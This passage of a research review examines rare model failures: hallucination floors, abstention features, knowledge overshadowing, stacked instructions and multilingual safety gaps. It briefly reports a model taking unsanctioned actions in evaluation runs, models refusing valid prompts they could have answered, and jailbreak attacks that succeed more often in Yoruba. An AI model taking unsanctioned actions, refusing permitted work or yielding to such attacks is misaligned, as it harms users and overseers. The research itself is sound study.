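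Three of the four had already turned up in a search of about 141,000 transcripts from cyber evaluations in which Claude might have had internet access. That is a rate of one in 47,000, around 2,600 times the overall rate. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21% of AISI's runs, although that figure covers a single model and a wider range of misconduct. A failure of this general kind can therefore look extremely rare or routine, depending on which contexts are counted.

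### Collecting examples of rare failures

Researchers need examples of a failure to learn what it looks like, because a forecast only estimates how often it will happen. Waiting for rare failures to occur is an inefficient way to collect those examples. If one reply in 100,000 fails, collecting 1,000 examples takes about 100 million replies.

In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested whether there is a way that takes less computation. They took 20 real user prompts and sampled 50 million short replies to each from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model. A program labelled every reply for seven simple behaviours, such as swearing or including a Chinese character. The researchers then chose 21 pairs of a prompt and a behaviour, with probabilities from one in 100,000 to one in ten.

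The task is to build a sampler, a modified version of the model that shows the behaviour at least 10% of the time. For the rarest behaviours, this means making them about 10,000 times more likely. The sampler should also produce the same mix of examples as the original model. If p(y) is the original probability of a reply y and p(S) is the total probability of the behaviour, then

share of examples that should be y = p(y)/p(S)

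For example, if the behaviour has a probability of one in 100,000 and one particular reply showing it has a probability of one in 500,000, that reply should make up a fifth of the examples. Xun and colleagues score a sampler on whether it covers the natural examples and whether its own examples are realistic.

None of the methods was faithful while using little compute. Writing special system prompts or adding a direction to the activations took little compute, but the results stopped improving after about 100,000 runs of the model. Fine-tuning on natural examples kept improving and caught up after about a million runs, but it needs the compute-intensive examples that the sampler is supposed to replace. More elaborate training methods from earlier work did no better.

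The interference hypothesis is hard to test on rare failures. Adding a direction to the activations can produce plenty of failures, but it also changes the activations researchers want to examine, so any unusual overlap they find might come from the added direction.

PosteriorBench also shows that a rare failure can occur without a rare input. Its behaviours are rare replies to fixed, fairly ordinary prompts. The model computes the same activations for a prompt each time, so the difference between a reply that contains swearing and one that doesn't begins with the random sampling of words, not with interference in reading the prompt. Interference could still make the behaviour more likely for some prompts than for others. Elicitation probabilities measure how likely the behaviour is for each prompt, so comparing them for common and rare prompts with the same meaning would test whether rarity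 raises the risk. Jones and colleagues did not sort their queries this way.

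## Honesty about rarely mentioned facts

A model that lacks knowledge of an obscure fact fails at honesty only if it gives an answer anyway instead of admitting the gap. *KGHaluBench* (2026) tests models on facts from a database about people, places and other entities. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both described 38.8% of the entities correctly, but Llama described 30% falsely and Gemma 58.7%. The two models had about the same amount of knowledge, but Llama abstained (declined to answer for lack of knowledge) on 31% of the questions and Gemma on less than 3%.

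A model can also fail to produce a fact it has stored. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses "confabulation" for errors that persist however the question is worded, probably because the fact is missing or inaccessible, and "semantic illusion" for errors on questions that the model answers correctly in another wording. Interference could explain why a model doesn't produce a stored fact, or why it misjudges whether it has the fact, but it can't explain the absence of a fact the model never learned.

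Kandpal and colleagues (2023) found that models answer factual questions more accurately when the relevant entities appear together more often in training text, and Mallen and colleagues (2023) found that accuracy is higher for more popular entities. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, found the same pattern with Polish athletes, cities, writers and musicians, sorted into ten groups by Wikipedia page views. Bielik-11B, a Polish model, answered 6% of questions correctly about the least-viewed group and 68% about the most-viewed.

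The pattern is not universal. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) tested how well models match medical terms to their codes in SNOMED CT, a standard list of clinical concepts. A concept's frequency in 100,000 hospital discharge summaries had almost no correlation with the models' hallucination rate for it (−0.04). However, the code for a common illness may be rare in training text, so hospital records may not reflect how often the models had seen it.

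### A floor set by facts seen once

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a statistical explanation of false answers that doesn't involve interference. It applies to facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Einstein's birthday appears in many documents, but a less famous person's may appear only once, in an obituary.

The key quantity is the singleton rate (sr), the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. Suppose a training set has ten statements about birthdays. Five give Einstein's, three give another celebrity's, and the other two each give the birthday of a different person whose birthday appears nowhere else. The singleton rate is then 2/10, or 20%.

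This share is also an estimate, by a method Alan Turing devised, of how often the next statement will concern someone the training set has never mentioned. A model can't have learned those people's birthdays. But the first stage of training teaches it to produce text like the training text, in which people state birthdays and seldom write that they don't know them. It will therefore state birthdays for unfamiliar people too, and nearly all of them will be wrong. The model may have memorized the facts that appear only once, which are used here mainly to estimate how common unseen facts are.

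Kalai and colleagues proved that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

E is the number of possible wrong answers to each question, which is 364 for birthdays, and N is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to its more confident responses and how often those responses occur in the training distribution.

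With a singleton rate of 20%, 100 million training examples and a perfectly calibrated model, the second term is 0.5% and the third is 1.5%, so the model must be wrong at least 18% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also proved that some calibrated model can keep its error rate to about 20.1% in this case, so the lower bound is close to the best achievable result. With only a million examples, the third term grows to 12% and the lower bound drops to about 8%.

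In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version that did not include questions or "I don't know" responses. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of that bound becomes vacuous once the training set is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements, and adds new lower bounds.

A model can get below the floor by giving up calibration. For example, it could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and reply "I don't know" to everything else. The first stage of training discourages this, because a model with a large δ could lower its loss just by rescaling its probabilities. Later training could teach the model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". On such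 a test, a random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, so guessing scores better on average than abstaining.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that tests state a confidence threshold, t, then give 1 point for a correct answer and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong one. If t is 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would then expect to score 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 by answering and 0 by abstaining. Answering gives a higher expected score than abstaining only if the model is more than 90% sure.

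The error floor would be the same for a network with unlimited dimensions, so interference can only add errors above it. Kalai and colleagues list a second source of errors, which is that some models cannot represent a distinction well however much data they see. Interference would belong in this category. To measure its contribution, researchers would need to test the model on facts it had seen often enough to learn.

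### How a model decides whether it can answer

The statistical account explains the pressure to guess, but not why a model that has learned to abstain does so when asked about one obscure person and answers when asked about another.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for the mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. They trained a second network to reproduce part of the model's computation with 30 million features. They traced which features activated which others on a given prompt, then tested the result by changing those features in the original model.

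When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised and said it could find no record of such a person. The apology came from "can't answer" features, which appear to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something, and which features for unfamiliar names strengthened. When the model was asked about Michael Jordan, features for Jordan activated "known answer" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model replied "Basketball".

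Changing the features mostly had the expected effects. Switching on the "known answer" features made the model assign Batkin a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Suppressing them sometimes made it answer the Jordan question with words like "Underspecified".

The mechanism can fail on a half-familiar name. When asked to name a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model chose a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Several "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Without any intervention, it also declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study.

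Lindsey and colleagues think they have found only part of the mechanism. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question, and the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Their method gave satisfying results on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Similar features exist in other models. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked two Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They used sparse autoencoders to find features that were active almost only on known entities, and others that were active almost only on unknown ones. One of the "unknown" features responded to the misspelled name "Michael Joordan" and to a made-up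 Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine".

Strengthening that feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B decline to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and removing its direction from the weights made the model decline far less often. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The features came from the version of Gemma without chat training, so fine-tuning seems to have linked an existing representation of familiarity to a new behaviour, declining to answer.

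Later parts of the network normally retrieve facts about an entity by attending to its name, and strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced this attention. If the feature activates by mistake for an entity the model knows, it could therefore make the model decline to answer and also make the fact harder to retrieve.

Claude 3.5 Haiku declines factual questions by default and answers only when the name is familiar enough. A weak familiarity signal therefore leads it to decline, whereas a weak harm signal leads to missed refusals. False answers should be fairly rare for the most obscure names and most common for names that are familiar enough to switch off the default but whose details the model lacks.

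Some models instead answer by default. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, asked Qwen3-1.7B 784 questions, including 153 about obscure facts that were probably in its training data. The model got about two-thirds of those 153 wrong and declined none of them. All 147 of its refusals were on questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all of those questions name a year. The model seems to have learned to decline questions that mention recent dates, rather than questions whose answers it was unsure of.

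Kazei found no distinct feature for false answers in this model, which suggests that the model answers by default and gives a false answer when it lacks the fact. Pushing the model's activations along a refusal direction made most false answers begin like refusals, but only about a third continued as refusals. Pushing them the opposite way turned most refusals into false answers and left correct answers intact. The direction therefore controls whether the model starts to refuse rather than which facts it has stored.

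Brzezinka found a similar gap between familiarity and abstention. In all four model families tested, a probe could distinguish real Polish entities from invented ones before the model answered. But only one of the twelve models, Gemma-4-12B, ever declined to answer. Moving its activations towards "unfamiliar" raised its refusal rate on well-known entities from 24% to 100%, and moving them towards "familiar" lowered its refusal rate on unknown ones from 73% to zero. The other models had information about familiarity but hadn't learned to abstain based on it.

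### Interference or a misplaced threshold

In the Karpathy case, the familiarity features were right, because the model did recognise the name. The model's mistake was to treat a familiar name as a sign that it could answer the question, which is a miscalibrated threshold rather than interference. A model with unlimited dimensions could make the same mistake if its training had seldom paired familiar names with questions it couldn't answer.

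Interference might still contribute. Features for deep learning or famous papers could overlap with the "known answer" direction and push its reading over the threshold. Lindsey and colleagues did not measure this. When they suppressed the "known answer" features, they removed the genuine signal from Karpathy's name along with any interference, so the model should have declined under either explanation. A better test would remove only what the other features add to the reading.

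Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, provide data on the threshold. They gave answerable and unanswerable questions to ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Some of the unanswerable questions had no definite answer, and others came with a text that lacked the information needed to answer them. For each question, the researchers took the model's score for the most likely first token of an answer and subtracted its score for the most likely first token of an abstention. If this margin is positive, the model leans towards answering. The margin's sign matched what the model then did 98% of the time.

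The margin distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUC of 0.81. On the test questions, the models leaned towards answering 30% of the unanswerable ones and towards abstaining on 32% of the answerable ones. A threshold that was simply too lenient would make the first error much more common than the second. In signal detection terms, the threshold is almost exactly midway between the two groups (c = −0.03), but the groups overlap heavily (d′ = 1.0). These are averages, so individual models could still have badly placed thresholds that cancel out.

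The researchers then identified the parts of each network that push towards answering or abstaining. The parts that favour answering tend to act earlier, and the later parts that favour abstaining are often too weak to reverse the decision. Making the abstaining parts up to three times stronger cut the share of unanswerable questions that were answered from 30% to 20%, but raised abstentions on answerable questions from 32% to 42%. This has nearly the same effect as moving the threshold, since d′ rises only to about 1.1.

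A small classifier that read each part's contribution separately did much better. It wrongly abstained on only 13% of answerable questions and raised the share of correct decisions from 69% to 81%, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.8. The network therefore has useful information that it loses when it adds the contributions. Interference could cause this loss by mixing the signal with disturbance, but giving the parts the wrong weights in the sum could also cause it, even if no features overlap.

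Training can also improve a model's familiarity signal without making the model larger. Brzezinka compared two models before and after further training on Polish text, which left their architecture unchanged. The correlation between the probe's familiarity score and an entity's page views rose from 0.10 to 0.28 in one model and from 0.19 to 0.36 in the other. The simplest explanation is more exposure to the entities, although the training may also have moved the feature directions apart.

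Results from Llama also hint that training matters. According to Kazei, its developers found questions that Llama 3 answered confidently but wrongly, and trained it to decline them. The published accounts of Qwen3 and Gemma describe no equivalent. On two sets of trivia questions, predictions of whether Llama 3.2 3B would answer correctly were 21 to 25 percentage points better when based on its activations than when based on the question's wording. This advantage was much larger than in the Qwen or Gemma models. The same training might explain why Llama abstained so much more than Gemma in *KGHaluBench*.

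### Common facts that crowd out rare ones

A model can also give a false answer because a more common fact resembles the one the user asked for. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that named Kim Jong Un when asked for a famous singer in North Korea, because "North Korea" influenced the answer more than "singer" did.

To measure this effect, they trained models from scratch on artificial statements in common and rare versions. The two versions share some tokens, differ in others and have different correct endings. For example, "Happy New" should lead to "Year" and "Happy Groundhog" to "Day". If the first is far more common, the model may complete the second as "Happy Groundhog Year". The measure is

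R = (rate of the common ending after the rare prompt) / (rate of the common ending after the common prompt)

If the model writes "Year" after "Happy New" 90% of the time and after "Happy Groundhog" 45% of the time, R is 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues varied how many times more often the common version appeared, from 2 to 100. R rose in proportion to the logarithm of this ratio, P:

R = α log(P/P₀)

Here α and P₀ are constants fitted to the data. Going from 2:1 to 10:1 therefore adds as much to R as going from 10:1 to 50:1. The same kind of formula held for model size and for the prompt's length relative to the words that distinguish it. Formulas fitted to the artificial data predicted the error rates of models fine-tuned on ordinary language with an average relative error of 8%.

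In this account, the failure depends on how rare a fact is compared with its competitors. A fact that appears 100,000 times can overshadow a similar one that appears a thousand times. The singleton rate, by contrast, counts only facts that appear once. The failure also looks like interference, because a strong common feature overwhelms a weak rare one, as when A and B shared a dimension in the toy example. Zhang and colleagues describe it as competition between representations.

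But they left examining the model's representations for future work. Larger models also made more of these errors, even though they usually have more dimensions, which counts against a shortage of room as the cause. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models compress their knowledge more and so merge rare facts into common patterns. The model might also have learned to ignore the distinguishing word, which gives the right ending 100 times out of 101 when the ratio is 100:1. This shortcut doesn't require features to overlap.

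Their remedy shows that the rare information is often present but weak. It compares the model's predictions with and without the overlooked word, then favours the continuations that the word makes more likely. In the best cases, this raised the share of exactly correct answers by 13 to 28 percentage points on three tests, without retraining. On their own test, Mistral-7B's score rose from 22% to 50% on one type of question. Strengthening a weak signal would help whether interference or a learned preference for the common answer was overriding it.

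Lu and colleagues found a correlation between their interference score and errors in recalling facts. This is still the most direct evidence connecting false answers to overlapping representations, but it concerns whether the model answers correctly, not whether it admits that it doesn't know.

### Frontier models in 2026

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so abstaining neither raises nor lowers it. Even the best models scored only slightly above zero when Artificial Analysis (2025), the company that runs the benchmark, launched it that November.

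Scores have since risen sharply. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%, so it answers about 12% of the questions wrongly. This result includes a fallback, which *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains for an earlier Fable model. When the model refuses a question, the fallback passes it to another Claude model so that safety refusals don't count as failures.

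The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all questions the model didn't get right. The figures imply a rate of about 57% (12 out of 21) for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest-scoring model, so its lead comes mainly from knowing more. Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, at 4%. Artificial Analysis breaks the results down by subject, not by how often each fact appears in training text, so it's unclear whether the remaining false answers concern the rarest facts or half-familiar ones.

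LFM3-1.7B, with only 1.7 billion parameters, has the next-lowest rate, 8%. This may partly reflect excessive caution. But the model presumably has fewer dimensions than the leading ones and stores far fewer facts. It still seldom gives a false answer instead of admitting ignorance, so having fewer dimensions does not force a model to guess.

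## Following instructions in unusual combinations

Most instructions are common, such as "write three paragraphs" or "don't use commas", but a prompt can combine them in a way the model has never seen. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) used 36 kinds of instruction. These form about 1.25 billion possible sets of twelve, of which roughly 24 million contain no contradiction. A model is unlikely to have seen any particular one of these in training.

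If interference causes failures on prompts that combine instructions in unusual ways, errors should increase with the number of instructions active at once, because each one interferes with how the model reads the others. Errors should also be more common when the model represents the instructions along similar directions. To be evidence of interference, both effects must be larger than the difficulty of the individual instructions would explain, since a longer list gives the model more chances to fail even without interference.

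### The baseline for independent errors

If a model follows each of ten instructions 98% of the time and its failures are independent, it follows all ten about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰). With 50 instructions, the rate is 36%. A low success rate on a long list is therefore evidence of interference only if it is below the rate expected from independent failures.

Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, tested the baseline with instructions from IFEval, a benchmark whose instructions a program can check. They gave models from 2024 and early 2025 the same writing tasks with one to ten compatible instructions, then predicted how often the models would follow all ten. Predictions made by multiplying the success rates for each instruction on its own were off by 34 percentage points on average. The average error fell to 2 points when they instead used each instruction's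 success rate with all ten present.

*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reports that GPT-4o, in that study, followed 94% of instructions when given one at a time and 85% when given ten. If failures were independent, GPT-4o would follow all ten about 54% of the time at the 94% rate and about 20% of the time at the 85% rate. It followed all ten 21% of the time. More than half of the fall from 94% to 21% is therefore due to having more instructions to fail. The rest occurs because the model follows each instruction less reliably when there are others, and only that part needs an explanation such as interference.

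### Stacking instructions

Vasileva tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 Opus, with one to twelve instructions in a prompt. Programs checked every result. The average success rate for a single instruction in a list of k closely followed

success rate = 72.0% × 0.922^(k − 1)

Each added instruction lowered the success rate of all of them by about 8%. When given eight instructions, the models followed 41% of them, but followed all eight only 5.7% of the time. The longer lists didn't contain harder instructions, and their order made almost no difference.

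If every model followed every instruction 41% of the time and failures were independent, the rate would be less than 0.1%, far below the 5.7%. Averages are misleading here because the models differ so much. Over the whole test, GPT-5.5 followed every instruction in 64% of prompts, while Llama 3.1 70B did so in 12%.

Within each model, failures on different instructions were nearly independent, with an average correlation of 0.067 (0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always fail together). The most correlated pairs of instructions, at around 0.5, depended on the same part of the reply. For example, a reply with the wrong number of sentences breaks a sentence-count rule and can also break a rule about the first letter of each sentence. Vasileva concludes that the collapse comes from accumulation, not from interference between pairs of instructions.

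This is good evidence against the idea that particular pairs clash, but it doesn't rule out interference in general. Independence explains why following all eight instructions is much harder than following one, but not why the model follows each one less reliably as the list grows. General cross-talk could cause that decline by making every reading noisier, and the failures could still be nearly independent.

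Some of the decline has more ordinary causes. When Vasileva gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a larger output limit, the loss per added instruction fell from 27% to 12%. The model had presumably been using up its limit on reasoning before it finished the answer. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused to attempt about half of the prompts they failed, although all of those prompts had valid answers.

Rules about structure, such as the number of sentences, lost reliability twice as fast as rules about words. Vasileva attributes this to the model having to track a structural rule throughout its reply, which it doesn't need to do to include one required word.

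Across three models, taking the best of five attempts raised the success rate by at most 22 to 24 percentage points, whereas independent attempts would have raised it by 51 to 54. A model therefore tends to fail repeatedly on the same prompt. Fixed overlaps between the features in a prompt would cause this, but so would the prompt being hard.

Vasileva also gave the models pairs of contradictory instructions, and all 15 models showed the same preferences. When told both to avoid the letter "e" and to include the word "telephone", they tended to include the word. Random interference would not lead separately trained models to the same choice. Vasileva warns that an attacker might use a long list of instructions to make a model ignore a safety rule, but did not test this.

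### When added rules make the task harder

*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) used much longer lists. Five models wrote a short essay given 10 to 160 rules, and a program checked whether the essay followed each rule. The table compares Claude Sonnet 5's results with those expected if rules failed independently and each stayed as reliable as it was in a list of ten.

| Number of rules | Replies that followed every rule | Expected from independent failures |
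|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.8% | 93.8% |
| 20 | 75.0% | 88% |
| 40 | 23.8% | 77% |
| 80 | 0% | 60% |

The model did far worse than the baseline. The real gap is probably wider, because every list included the same five rules, such as an exact number of paragraphs, and the added rules only required or banned particular words, which is usually easier.

But the added rules also make the task itself harder. The essay has a fixed range of lengths, so each of the dozens of required words leaves the writer less freedom. A person would face the same difficulty, and so would a network with unlimited dimensions. Kutomanov makes this objection to nearly all tests that stack instructions, because the instructions apply to the same text and so constrain one another.

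In one example from Harada and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept lines of code within a length limit 97% of the time when that was the only style rule, but only 2% when there were five others. One of the other rules required a licence notice, a block of prose that can easily run past the limit. If the notice caused the failures, the two rules conflicted in the text the model wrote, and not necessarily in its activations.

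Kutomanov designed a test in which no rule affects whether a model can follow any other. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, had to copy a meaningless list of words while applying rules that each replaced one word with another. After 642,430 replacements, Kutomanov estimated that the model could follow 37 or 38 rules with 95% accuracy under the easiest conditions.

More rules still caused more errors, but the effect was modest. Each doubling of the number of rules divided the odds of a correct replacement by about 1.5. If the model was right 98% of the time, doubling the number of rules would lower that to 97%. A word's position in the reply mattered much more. Each doubling of the position divided the odds by about 14 past a certain point, which ranged from about the 80th word in short texts to the 600th in the longest.

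The model also made more errors when a larger share of the words needed replacing. With eight rules and a text made from eight different words, all of which needed replacing, it got about half of the replacements right. With the same number of rules and 64 different words, it got nearly all of them right, even though the text was longer. This would fit interference if a rule causes cross-talk mainly when the model is applying it or has just done so. Kutomanov suggests that neighbouring replacements compete for a limited ability to apply rules, but measured only the errors, not their cause.

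### New kinds of instruction and small changes of wording

Some benchmarks use unfamiliar instructions instead of unfamiliar combinations. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, which has 58 kinds of instruction that are not among the 25 in IFEval. One requires the response to contain two statements for every question. Each prompt contains at most two such instructions, so the benchmark provides little evidence about how models handle long lists of instructions.

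Many leading models scored above 80% on IFEval in mid-2025, but GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench, which uses new instructions. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that models had overfitted to the familiar instructions. However, they also chose the new instructions to be challenging, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of unfamiliarity alone.

Their training experiments separate the two better. They trained a model on the IFEval instructions but changed the numbers in them. For example, the maximum number of sentences was between 20 and 40 in training and between 1 and 20 in the test. This model consistently scored lower on IFEval than a model trained on the test range. A model trained on a wider range that included the test values did as well as the one trained on the test range, or better.

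Models trained on prompts with up to five or six instructions also did better than those trained with fewer per prompt, even though the tests never used more than three. Training that included 29 further kinds of instruction, none of which appear in either benchmark, raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench. The network had the same number of dimensions throughout, so much of the original weakness came from its earlier training rather than from a fixed shortage of dimensions. The new training could also have rearranged the model's feature directions, but nobody checked.

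Small wording changes can cause failures too. Kutomanov describes a test by Dong and colleagues that presents each IFEval task in several close variants and gives credit only if the model succeeds on all of them. Scores fell by as much as 61.8%, and by 18.3% for GPT-5, the most consistent model. The IFEval prompts have been public since 2023, so the original wording may have appeared more often in training, though a paraphrase is not necessarily rarer in ordinary text.

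Newer models show a similar drop on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts, arranged in groups of four close variants. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

Independent errors alone would cause a drop of this kind, since four answers that are each correct 97% of the time are all correct only 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also built the groups from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong, so the scores don't represent easy questions in general. The exam measures consistency rather than safety. Visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers, and only 52 of the prompts test whether a model follows restrictive or formatting instructions.

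### Rules in long conversations

The rules in a system prompt have to hold for the whole conversation, which may run for many turns. In SEQUOR, another test that Kutomanov describes, models had to obey rules for 50 turns, with the rules taken from real conversations. Accuracy fell by more than 11% between the first turn and the last when models had one rule to follow, and by more than 38% when they had several. The drop with one rule is uncertain, because the model that judged the replies wrongly rejected 11.5% of correct ones. The drop with several rules is harder to dismiss, although the rules again applied to the same replies.

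Reminders can restore much of the loss. In MMMT-IF, a 2024 test with up to six rules spread over 20 turns, repeating all the rules at the end of the input raised the share of rules that models followed by 22 points. A reminder doesn't reduce the number of rules in force, so that number alone can't have caused the failures. The models seem to have given too little weight to rules from earlier in the conversation. In the terms used for refusal, this looks more like a weak signal than extra noise, though a stronger signal would also help overcome interference.

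Where the rules appear also matters, but the effect differs between models. Eliav put the same 160 rules either in the system prompt or in the user's message. Claude Haiku followed 6.6 percentage points more of them when they were in the user's message, while Gemini Flash followed 8.7 points fewer. Differences in how developers trained the models to treat system prompts could easily explain this.

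### What happens inside the model

*On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) comes closest to isolating the effect of an extra instruction. It takes problems in mathematics, coding and question answering that a model has already solved, and adds an instruction that the successful answer already met. Success rates fell significantly. Because the same answer would still be correct, the added instruction can't have made the problem harder in the way that a required word makes an essay harder. Part of the fall could be chance, since a model that solves a problem once may fail on a second try. The fair comparison is therefore with the success rate when the model is asked again without the instruction.

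The paper has "interference" in its title, but it measures how much the model attends to the added instructions, not whether their directions overlap with those of other features.

In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) looked at activations when models ignored an unstated requirement. In a well-known example, a user asks whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, and many models recommend walking, even though the car has to be there. The researchers wrote 100 scenarios in several versions, including one where the requirement applies, one where it doesn't and one that states it outright.

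A probe could tell from the activations whether the requirement applied, with 94.5% accuracy in Qwen3-14B and 88% in GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers then copied activations from the version that stated the requirement into the version that only implied it. This multiplied the odds of the right answer over the tempting one by about 600 in Qwen but had almost no effect in GPT-OSS. GPT-OSS therefore seems to represent the requirement without using it, much as some models detect harm in Swahili but don't refuse. However, the probe may have relied partly on differences in wording between the versions, and the intervention changed only one token's activations at one layer.

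Li and colleagues studied one requirement at a time, so their results don't show what happens when several instructions are active together. No published study appears to have measured the overlap between the representations of several instructions while a model followed some and not others. Harada and colleagues left the internal mechanism to future work, and Vasileva drew conclusions about interference only from the models' replies. Four of the models Vasileva tested have public weights, so researchers could calculate Lu and colleagues' interference score for the same sets of instructions and check whether it predicts which sets the models fail to follow.

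## Rival explanations and the experiments that separate them

Several explanations other than interference also predict missed refusals on rare inputs. To tell them apart, researchers have to look at other evidence, such as false refusals and the effects of retraining and model size.

Rival explanations include safety training that did not cover a language or format, a harm signal too weak or displaced to reach the threshold, and tokenisation that splits up harmful phrases.

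Poor understanding of the input can cause safety failures, but it can also hide them. Anyanwu and colleagues found that attacks on GPT-4o Mini succeeded 18% of the time in English and 41% in Yoruba, while the success rate against Aya 101 was 35 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English. They attribute Aya's result to its very low comprehension score (0.28) rather than to better safety. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) analyses 1.9 million responses from 61 configurations of closed models. It uses a statistical model to estimate how difficult a language is to process in general, separately from the safety gap on particular prompts. Contrary to the usual expectation, 22 of the configurations were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages.

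### Safety training that shapes only the first words

In 2024, Qi and colleagues found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. The model learns to begin with something like "Sorry, I cannot" and then continues much as it would have without safety training. If the reply begins differently, the training does little to prevent a harmful answer.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) explain why this happens in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of p, the training signal on that token's score is proportional to 1 − p. If an untrained model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.02 after a harmful request, the signal is 98% of its maximum. Once the reply has begun as a refusal, the next tokens are easier to predict, so the signal shrinks. In two Llama models, the probability of the correct token rose steeply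 after the opening and then levelled off. Lyu and colleagues note that a probability of about 0.5 is already high for ordinary language, but at that level the signal is still half its maximum, so the effect is weaker than in their theorem, which assumes probabilities close to 1.

Later work suggests that this shallowness depends on how developers train the model. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a request before deciding how to respond, which spreads the changes from training across the whole assessment. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that information about harm gets stronger as a harmful reply continues, and that this information is clearest when the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn is inserted. But protecting more of the opening may not be enough, because Lyu and colleagues found that models can switch to harmful text even after a long refusal.

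This explanation is not specific to rare inputs. It would be if safety training had taught the model to open with a refusal only in common languages and left an apology in Yoruba unlikely, which would be a form of missing coverage.

### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | False refusals on rare inputs | Wider model, same data | A few examples from the rare context | Do errors follow feature angles among equally rare inputs? |
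|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interference | Rise, unless the overlaps share a sign | Fewer errors | Little help, unless the overlaps share a sign | Yes |
| Missing coverage | Little change | Little change | Large help | No |
| Weak or displaced signal | Stay the same or fall | Little change | Help by correcting the threshold | No |
| Poor understanding | Rise | Fewer errors if understanding improves | Little help | No |
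| Tokenisation | Rise | Little change | Little help | No, they follow the number of fragments |
| Shallow training | Little change | Little change | Help if they teach refusals | No |

These are tendencies, and the causes can act together. In the earlier refusal example, a model with a signal of 0.7 and doubled cross-talk missed 26% of harmful requests. Restoring the signal to 1 cuts this to 5.5%, and halving the cross-talk cuts it to 10%. The reductions, about 21 and 16 percentage points, add up to more than 26 because either repair alone would prevent many of the same failures, so asking what share of the failures each cause explains makes little sense.

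### Adding examples from rare languages

A few examples do help, as the latent-gate repair showed. Aziz and colleagues also tested whether examples from one low-resource language help a classifier recognise harm in another. They scored the classifier with F1, which combines missed detections and false alarms into a number from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect. For Gemma, the average was 0.912 when the examples came from the test language and 0.908 when they came from a different one. The figures were 0.843 and 0.792 for Qwen, and 0.804 and 0.628 for Llama. Gemma's small drop suggests a shift that many languages share, rather than a separate overlap between harm and each language's own feature. Llama's larger drop is more compatible with language-specific causes.

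Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tested missing coverage on a much larger scale. They replaced the harmful words in harmful English requests with labelled blanks, translated these templates, and filled the blanks with harmful or harmless words in each language. They then fine-tuned models on refusals and harmless answers in 44 languages, and trained them further on preferences between the models' own replies. The test used different requests and included 16 languages absent from the training data.

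| Model | Harmful answers, trained languages | Harmful answers, other languages | False refusals outside English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.2% → 1.1% | 11.0% → 2.3% | 10.3% → 6.3% |
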